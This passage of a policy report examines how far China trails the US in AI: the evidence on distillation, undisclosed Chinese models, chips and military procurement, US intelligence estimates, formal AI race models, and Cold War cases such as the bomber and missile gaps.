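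Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington believes it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side had a reason to prefer its own answer. Toner, who supports stronger protection for American laboratories, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary" factor.

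### Linwei Ding and the theft of trade secrets

Toner warned that a narrow focus on distillation could distract from older kinds of theft, and one such case has gone through the courts. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets. According to Axios, prosecutors accused him of sharing them with two Chinese companies. He copied large amounts of confidential material while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the specialised AI chips Google designs for itself.

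Ding's conviction in January 2026 was the first under the Economic Espionage Act in a case about AI. The evidence against him held up at trial, a test none of the distillation allegations has faced. The verdict doesn't show that the stolen material improved any Chinese model. Stolen chip designs in particular are of limited use without a leading factory to make the chips.

### Are Chinese models close only because they copy?

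A company that only copied other models would never be the first to reach a new capability, because it would need a model that already had it. Chinese models have generally followed American ones, which is consistent with copying. The timing is also consistent, since the longest lag in Epoch AI's data, fourteen months, ended before late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, and later lags have been shorter. But a company with fewer chips would also tend to follow, and Chinese developers gained a great deal of experience over the same period, which could explain the shorter lags.

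The length of the lag is harder to explain by copying alone. MiniMax switched to a new teacher model within a day, and if the agencies are right about Fable 5, Moonshot used one within six weeks. Copying should therefore let Chinese models follow within weeks or a couple of months. Most measured lags have been four months or more, so something other than access to a teacher must be holding Chinese companies back. The obvious candidate is computing power. Skill at building models also matters, since developers in many other countries can use American models more easily than Chinese developers can, yet the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Some developers outside China may avoid copying because the terms of service forbid it, which weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it.

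A distilled model should also do well on the kinds of task in its training examples and worse on unfamiliar tasks or those the original model refuses to do. Several results are consistent with this. DeepSeek's V4 did much worse on CAISI's private software test than on the public one, and Kimi K3 was far better at office work than at hacking, which Claude's filters restrict. GLM-5.2 was also far weaker at hacking than GPT-5.5, one of the models that Z.ai allegedly distilled. However, tuning to public benchmarks or a shortage of computing power could produce the same pattern.

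Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the hardest case to explain by copying. It matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in UK AISI's hacking tests, although Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Moonshot may have distilled some of the necessary skills from other American models, but it is unlikely to have got them by querying Mythos at scale.

If Chinese progress came only from copying, the clearest prediction is that new models should stall, or the lag should grow, within a release or two of American companies cutting off access. This hasn't been cleanly tested yet because the blocking has been incomplete. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models* reports that OpenAI's February memo suggested its efforts had failed to end the practice. K3.1 Pro came out about seven weeks after the September advisory, and the hacking gap stayed within its earlier range, but Moonshot could have collected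 its data long before the advisory. Models that Chinese companies begin training in 2027 will be more informative, especially if the lag grows most in the skills that American developers protect best.

Training the same base model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, would directly measure the effect of distillation. Only the Chinese companies could do this at full scale. Until someone does, the evidence supports a real benefit from distillation, though its size is unknown, and contradicts the claim that copying is the whole explanation.

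### Could a company that distils take the lead?

The formula for L seems to rule out a student surpassing its teacher through pure imitation, because a student that matches its teacher perfectly has nothing further to learn from it. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned in their 2024 paper that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

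Developers usually go beyond pure imitation, though. They can discard the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves a programming problem in 30% of its attempts. If a team collects eight independent attempts and keeps only those that pass an automatic test, it will have at least one correct solution 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8). A student trained on the correct solutions may beat its teacher's 30%. A team can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model.

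In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds, so it can surpass its teacher on tasks where a computer can check the result. Anthropic believes that some of the campaigns were collecting tasks for this kind of training. A company that began by copying could therefore pull ahead in a particular skill, as Arena's voters thought K3 had done in front-end coding.

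Taking the overall lead would be much harder, because a student model has less to learn from its teachers as it nears the frontier. Past that point, the company has to pay for its own failed experiments, and the American advantage in chips matters most. But a company can put the money and time it saves by distilling today into its own research, so past copying doesn't prove that it can't lead later. American developers can also increase the work rivals must do on their own by keeping their strongest models private, because nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs.

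## What China does not disclose, and how US intelligence estimates it

Private models also make the two countries harder to compare. China could be hiding finished models, military systems, its total stock of chips, advances in chipmaking or entire state-directed projects. Some of these are much easier to hide than others, and US intelligence agencies say little in public about any of them.

### Unreleased models in both countries

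Developers usually finish a model weeks or months before customers can use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, so the public can't compare it with Chinese models on a site like Arena.

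A lag measured between release dates ignores these delays. The lag between the dates on which the two countries' developers finished models of equal ability is

true lag = L + u − c,

where L is the lag between the releases, u is how long the American developer held its model back and c is how long the Chinese developer did. Suppose L is five months. If the American company waited seven months and the Chinese company one, the true lag is eleven months. If the American company waited one month and the Chinese company eight, China got there two months earlier. Comparing public models can therefore mislead in either direction.

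Chinese models could secretly be as good at hacking as American ones only if Chinese developers held models back four to seven months longer than American developers do, which is the gap UK AISI measured. The known delays are shorter. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro within about a month of announcing it. But these are only the delays that companies disclosed, and a company hiding a model for a year would not have announced it.

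The Olympiad shows how the correction works. In November 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight mathematics model that it said reached gold standard on the same problems. An American model had reached that standard four months earlier, but anyone comparing released models in November might have concluded that the two countries were level at this kind of mathematics. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the problems and their solutions were public by the time DeepSeek's model attempted them.

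### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) keeps its most important systems secret but publicly requests bids for many smaller ones. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

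PLA units wanted AI to find ships and submarines, counter American satellites, recognise people by their faces or gait, make and detect deepfakes, and predict unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for software to help commanders make decisions. The PLA hopes this software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

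The requests mostly had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and had no access to classified documents. They did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. A request shows what a unit wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked.

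Contract awards are firmer evidence, because they show that a supplier was actually chosen. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 award notices that the center collected. State-owned companies won the most, but newer private suppliers and research institutions with no well-documented links to the defence sector also had a substantial role. An analyst who watched only the traditional arms makers would therefore miss part of the military effort.

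The PLA has also begun ordering commercial language models. By October 2025, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek's models and one referring to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry did not comment. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* adds that several defence companies had won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces.

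McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes three requests involving DeepSeek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a training ground for hackers that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". That August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, summarise documents and analyse flight paths. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. US rules bar the sale of H100s to China.

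Sixteen chips are enough to run a model but far too few to train a leading one. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the laboratory's sixteen chips would take about 74 years to match the training run for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest known model of 2025. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware but say they can't assess how much of it the PLA uses.

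They also write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government build China's most capable models. The orders fit this view, since a military with a much better model of its own would have less reason to ask for models that anyone can download. But the orders aren't strong evidence, because a secret model might be available only to a few elite units, and the people running it would not advertise for suppliers.

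### Supercomputers and chip stocks

Chinese laboratories competed for places on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, until about 2020, when they stopped entering their best new machines. China had more than 200 systems on the list in late 2019 and fewer than 50 by June 2025. In 2021 specialists reported that China had built two machines capable of more than 10^18 operations a second, a speed no computer on the list had then reached in the standard test. The US government had been adding Chinese supercomputer makers and centres to the Entity List since 2015, which gave them good reason not to disclose their suppliers.

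The supercomputers did not stay completely hidden, because their users wanted credit for their work. In a 2022 paper, Chinese researchers described using one to train an AI model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 10^18 operations a second. This was a remarkable feat of engineering, but at that speed the computer would need almost 16 years to perform as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4. Concealed supercomputers could hardly support a secret lead in general AI, though they may matter a great deal for designing nuclear weapons.

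China's stock of AI chips is hard to count. In March 2025, the think tank CSIS reported that, according to officials, Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, so the stockpile could have yielded up to a million chips before losses in assembly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a figure that on its own would badly understate how many it could sell.

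Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how many AI chips China has. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Legal sales also change the total, since the Trump administration opened a way in December 2025 to license exports of Nvidia's H200. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, whose owners at least know who their customers are.

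### Chipmaking and projects that the state directs

The lithography machine in Shenzhen is the best-documented secret Chinese project in this field. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished the prototype early that year. The machine could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

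The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, used information available up to 18 March 2025. It said that China had made progress in using older lithography machines to make 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining, but would struggle to make them well and in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet tools. The passage did not mention AI chips, although Huawei's Ascend chips use a 7-nanometre process. It also did not mention a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet tool, which, according to Reuters, existed or was nearly complete at the time. The agencies may not have known about the prototype, or they may have left it out to protect a source.

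The project shows that the Chinese state can organise a large technical effort in secret. It also became public within a year of the prototype's completion, which suggests that such secrets are hard to keep. The second conclusion is less reliable, because outsiders can learn only from projects that leak.

No comparable evidence has emerged of a secret state project to build a frontier model. Limits on researchers' travel, which some people take as a hint of one, are weak evidence. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Beijing reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them. Both concerns would also arise if the researchers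 knew only ordinary trade secrets.

### What the threat assessments tell the public

ODNI's unclassified threat assessments are the closest thing the public has to an official American estimate of Chinese AI. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who state a likelihood to use fixed terms, each with a range. "Likely" or "probably" means 55–80%, and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst could think a secret Chinese lead very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because there were few sources.

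The main public judgements on Chinese AI in the last two editions are these.

| Edition | Judgement | Likelihood stated |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | China has a national strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | "Almost certainly" (95–99%) |
| March 2025 | The PLA plans to use language models for deception, fake news and attacks on networks | "Probably" (55–80%) |
| March 2026 | China is "the most capable competitor" in AI | None |
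| March 2026 | China aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030 | None |

The 95–99% is the probability that China has a strategy, and the agencies gave no odds that it would succeed. China's State Council had published the goal of leading the world by 2030 in its 2017 plan, so learning of it hardly required secret intelligence. The agencies may have left the probability word out of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) because they treated the aim as a fact, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean that they changed their minds.

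Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 edition to the Senate. Her written statement (ODNI, 2026) repeats the 2030 aim and adds that "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.," widespread use of AI brings risks. It does not indicate how likely that is. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) shows that she left out both the aim and this remark when she spoke, but kept "most capable competitor". She may only have been saving time, since the aim remained in the report.

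Small details also change when others retell them. Defense One reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" extortion operation that used an AI tool in August 2025, but she did not name a country in either version of her statement.

The AI passages in both editions omit most of what a policymaker would want to know, including how many months China trails by, how many chips it has, whether its companies are holding back stronger models and whether its leaders want AGI. The agencies also don't describe their sources or any disagreement among themselves, although under the standards, analysts should explain major uncertainties and consider other explanations. ODNI offers policymakers more "in a classified setting", so these gaps may exist only in the public version.

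The Pentagon was slightly more specific in its annual report on China's military, released just before Christmas 2025. It wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop. By then the finding was about a year old, and public tests had already shown the same thing in more detail. The National Interest (2026) praised ODNI's 2026 edition as sharper than other recent strategy documents but criticized it for hedging on the most pressing threats, such as current hacking operations. On AI, the bigger problem is that the agencies claim so little that later events could hardly prove them wrong.

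### DeepSeek R1 as a case of warning

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, as did many leading American developers. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors had expected demand for its chips to keep growing. The release seemed to be strong evidence that US intelligence was monitoring Chinese AI poorly.

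DeepSeek had hidden very little. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, lists the information available beforehand. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023, covering its pursuit of AGI and the size of its new office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, had China's largest scheme of "computing vouchers", which repaid model developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) for computing power. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024.

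The company had also released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and its V3 model in December. Anyone could have tested both.

The Cipher Brief concedes that hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. A 1,950-square-metre office would hold perhaps two hundred people, and many Chinese start-ups had one like it. If a warning system had flagged every such company, people would soon have stopped reading its alerts. The computing vouchers pointed to a city with many technology firms and would not have singled out DeepSeek. The useful signs were technical, especially the November preview, and they gave about two months' warning.

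It was harder to see why DeepSeek mattered. An accurate report that a Hangzhou company had a good reasoning model might still have left officials unprepared for how investors and politicians would react. The Cipher Brief infers from senior officials' surprise that the agencies had not got beyond initial research. That is a reasonable guess, but three different failures could have caused the surprise. The agencies may have missed DeepSeek, noticed it but misjudged its importance, or given a good warning that busy officials didn't read during the change of administration.

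Deciding between these would require the agencies' dated reports from late 2024 and a record of who received them, both of which are classified. A congressional intelligence committee could compare the reports with what was public at the time and publish a short verdict without revealing any sources. Until one does, R1 is good evidence that officials were surprised but poor evidence of what the agencies knew. It is not evidence that China habitually conceals its work, since the model that caused the shock had been open to inspection.

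### Putting limits on a secret lead

An analyst can't prove that China has no hidden model ahead of the American ones, but can estimate what it would take to train one and look for traces. The estimate starts with computing power. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak for 120 days performs about 4 × 10^21 operations, so a developer would need roughly 120,000 of these chips to match Grok 4's training run in that time. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The table shows the requirements for training runs of different sizes.

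| Hypothetical secret model | Operations | H100-class chips for 120 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large a run as Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 120,000 | 170 megawatts |
| Four times larger | 2 × 10^27 | 480,000 | 670 megawatts |
| Grok 4's ability with methods ten times as efficient | 5 × 10^25 | 12,000 | 17 megawatts |

These figures cover only the final training run. A team trying to get ahead also needs computing power for experiments, many of which fail. If the experiments take three times as much computing power as the final run, the first model in the table would occupy 120,000 chips for sixteen months.

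China probably has enough chips for this in total. On paper, an Ascend 910C has about 80% of the performance of an H100, so 150,000 of them would be enough. That is a modest share of what Huawei could have made from its stockpile of TSMC dies. Taking that many chips out of circulation would leave fewer for everyone else and worsen the shortage that Lin Junyang described at Alibaba. An analyst could look for cancelled orders, higher rental prices and delayed models, but Chinese companies are already short of chips, so an additional shortage would be hard to recognise.

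Electricity is a weaker constraint. China generates so much that 170 megawatts would not show up in national figures, and a large aluminium smelter uses several times more. The site would be easier to find, because satellites can photograph new substations and rows of cooling equipment, but the photographs can't show whose model is running inside. A secret project that used part of an ordinary commercial data centre would look just like a cloud company with many customers.

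The researchers on a secret AI project may be harder to hide than its buildings. DeepSeek credited about 200 contributors in its V3 report, and most researchers who could do such work have published papers, given talks or worked with others who have. If dozens of them stopped publishing and left their employers at about the same time, colleagues would notice. CSET's watchboard listed such disappearances as a warning sign. But the sign is becoming less reliable because companies now let their researchers publish less, and travel limits keep people away from foreign conferences whether or not their work is secret.

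A company that hid its best model would also lose a lot of money, because customers, recruits and investors go to the company with the strongest product. Z.ai has shareholders to satisfy, and Moonshot became famous abroad because it released Kimi K3. Delaying a release by a few months for testing costs little, but a company that withheld a world-leading model for a year would lose customers to companies with weaker models. The state could pay or order a company to hide its model, and the House Homeland Security Committee's report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access suggests that these incentives could change. Even if foreign access were restricted, however, millions of Chinese users could still describe what the model does.

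A Chinese company could easily have an unreleased model a few months better than its public one, as American companies do. The checks above make a secret lead of a year over the best American models, including unreleased ones, much less likely. Such a lead would probably take more than 100,000 chips, a few hundred skilled people and a sponsor willing to forgo the income, all without attracting attention.

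This reasoning is weakest in the last row of the table. A developer with methods ten times as efficient would need only 12,000 chips, few enough to hide in one building. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls roughly threefold each year, so a tenfold advantage means being about two years ahead in methods. Good ideas have rarely stayed inside one laboratory for that long, because researchers change jobs and rivals find the same solutions. But nobody can rule out such a lead by counting chips, and DeepSeek succeeded partly by making better use of fewer chips.

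### Proposals for better monitoring

A Cipher Brief article proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a centre for "techno-economic" intelligence, with the power to direct collection on foreign technology, including technology with no direct military use. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's joint estimates, would publish a yearly forecast of which technologies matter most. The article also recommends loosening the rules on talking to American companies, because analysts have to clear several bureaucratic hurdles before they can approach one.

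Closer contact with industry would help with technical questions that few government analysts can answer. It would also give more influence to companies with a stake in the result, such as Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia, which wants to sell them chips. The existing rules are partly meant to stop intelligence agencies from gathering information on Americans. A new centre would also compete with other parts of the intelligence agencies for analysts and linguists.

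Probasco and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of public Chinese sources, which is cheap and produces evidence that officials can discuss openly. These sources are becoming harder to use. The requests the team studied are no longer online, and the team did not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so readers have to contact the team to check a quotation. In February 2025, China's internet regulator issued new measures to control what people share online about the military, according to War on the Rocks.

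That article proposes bringing back the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, perhaps within the Library of Congress. The service translated foreign news and documents for the US government during the Cold War. A public archive would preserve documents before they vanish and let independent experts correct bad translations, such as "AGI" for "general AI". It would also show Beijing which documents Americans find useful, but a delay before publication would reduce this risk, and Chinese officials can already learn a good deal from what American think tanks publish.

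*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. If the US government took over the development of AGI, the project would include a "Geopolitics Division" to track rivals' progress and plan for events such as a rival building AGI. Its staff would understand the technology better than most intelligence analysts do. But the project's budget and urgency would depend on the rival being close, so someone outside it would need to review the division's estimates. The paper separately recommends research on ways to verify international limits on AI, including controls in chips. These could reveal more than spying, but only if China agreed to them or the chips came from a supplier that had built them in.

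ODNI could improve its public assessment without any new organisation by applying its own standards to it. It could estimate how likely China is to have an unreleased model ahead of the best American one, and state its confidence in that judgement. Even "very unlikely, with low confidence" would give Congress more information than "most capable competitor" does. Officials might object that a sudden change in the estimate would alert Beijing to a new source, but the standards' probability ranges are wide enough to hide most changes.

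## What race models and Cold War cases show about misjudging a rival

A government that misjudges a rival may act on the mistake and change what the rival does next. Theorists have studied this problem with formal models of technology races. Declassified records from three early Cold War cases also let historians compare what Americans believed the Soviet Union had with what it really had.

### The security dilemma

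In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. One reason, according to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, is that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the idea to AI. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to start if belief in a race takes hold.

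How much such beliefs matter depends on what each side stands to gain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the state doesn't need to estimate the rival's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account because racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner.

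Suppose risk cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. If the rival is racing with probability p, the state can expect 3(1 − p) from holding back and 2 from racing, so it should hold back if p is below one third. An intelligence estimate that wrongly raised p from 20% to 50% could start a race that neither side wanted.

### A model in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety developers would give up in order to win. They assume that several teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The model has four main variables:

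- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random, and every value between 0 and µ is equally likely.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
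- The range of capability, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a score, which is a great deal if µ is 0.1 and rather little if µ is 10.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. For n teams, Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions:

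- With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. All choose s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en.
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.
- With public information, every team knows every capability. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

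### Two teams, worked through

If two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) with µ = 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, both choose full safety when they have no information, and there is no risk. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

With public information, the leader knows it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety to 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. Its score is then 1.4. The other team can match that only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain and a win worthless. If the leader were any more careful, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster.

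Now suppose the weaker team's capability is only 0.3. A leader who doesn't know this still chooses 0.75, but one who does can choose full safety and still win, because its score of 0.5 is more than the weaker team could reach even with no precautions. Knowing the rival's capability therefore removes the danger when the gap is large and greatly increases it when the gap is small.

Armstrong and colleagues find the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw. For two bitter rivals with µ of at least 2, their formulas simplify to 4/(3µ²) with private information and 1/µ − 1/(3µ²) with public information. The table gives results for several cases.

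| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

As µ grows, risk falls much faster with private information than with public information. With private information, a weak team wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of µ. Public information is dangerous whenever the teams are close in skill, which happens more often than both being weak. The last row is an exception, where skill matters little, the rivals are less hostile, and public information is safer than private.

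Armstrong and colleagues admit that outsiders have little power over what teams know. They also warn that secrecy can damage the trust rivals would need to reach an agreement.

The model doesn't cover teams that misjudge each other, but its formulas can be used to estimate what would happen if they did. If a leader at 1.5 believed that a rival at 0.3 was really at 1.4, it would accept a 90% risk of disaster for everyone in a race it could have won safely. If it instead believed that a rival at 1.4 was at 0.3, it would choose full safety and score 0.5, and a rival who noticed the mistake could win with safety just below 0.9.

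### What changes when luck plays a part

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption, since research depends partly on luck. They model two states competing for a dangerous military technology and keep the same trade-off between safety and speed. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

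P = exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is random. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the states behave as they do in Armstrong's model.

In both papers, greater enmity never makes a race safer, and private information is never safer than no information. Their results differ on public information. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information only when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above 6. In less decisive races it was safer, because close rivals gain little by cutting precautions when luck may decide the race anyway, and a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

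The threshold of 6 applies only to that example, whose values for µ and enmity make the risk almost the same under private and public information even when luck has no effect. With those values, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of just under 50% in both cases.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits AI better, because an AI system can do harm without being the most advanced.

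In both models, capabilities are fixed in advance and any increase in safety slows a team down. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that both states know how decisive the race is. They think decisiveness usually rises as a technology matures, and they warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to cut corners needlessly.

### The bomber gap

In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow saw between 12 and 20 of the new Soviet Bison bombers rehearsing for an air show. In July 1955 they counted 28 at another show, and Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice that number. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives these figures in a chapter of the CIA's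 *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified documents.

Air Force analysts had worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts and would grow more efficient, and that the Soviet Union would build a second factory. They also took it for granted that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, and reasoned that this would require about 500 bombers.

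CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the error by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so output was only about half the estimate. The Soviet Union may have flown every Bison it had at the 1955 show. Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but no one has confirmed this.

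The high estimate of Soviet bombers helped the Air Force justify a large bomber fleet of its own. Army Intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA economists.

### Sputnik

The bomber dispute was still deadlocked on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the American public, but accounts differ on how much it surprised the government. The National Security Archive (2020) lists it among the Soviet breakthroughs that US intelligence missed. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a CIA journal article, Ryan and Keeley (2017) say the Eisenhower administration knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of 1957.

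Both accounts may be partly right, since an agency can correctly forecast the year of an event without predicting the day. The CIA has an interest in defending its record, but it has released 59 documents on Sputnik and the Soviet missile programme that outsiders can check. No comparable release exists for the DeepSeek surprise of 2025.

Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not that it had many. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, which corrected any impression that the Soviets were far ahead in space. By then the alarm had helped secure funding for American science, students and about a dozen weapons programmes.

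Sputnik also settled the bomber dispute in the CIA's favour. In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence had essentially kept the earlier figure of 500 and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs".

### The missile gap

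In February 1960 the agencies completed an estimate of the number of missiles on launchers and ready to fire. The table compares that estimate with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

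Army and Navy intelligence predicted only 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, which was still far too many. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design. American analysts saw tests of the first model continue and expected a large deployment to follow, wrongly assuming that because the Soviets could build many missiles, they had decided to.

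Several people and organisations gained from the high estimates. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the manufacturer Convair wanted to sell them. An assistant to Convair's president told Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to run for president in 1960, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained by looking stronger than he was. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs.

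The Army and Navy, by contrast, stood to gain from low estimates. CIA and Air Force officials dismissed the two services' figures partly for that reason, but they were the closest to the truth. A motive to mislead is a good reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't prove that a claim is wrong.

Secrecy prolonged the overestimate of Soviet missiles. President Eisenhower knew that the bomber gap had been false and that U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force, but he couldn't tell Congress about the flights. Analysts at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, thought it cautious to assume an attack with 150 or 250 missiles, and didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

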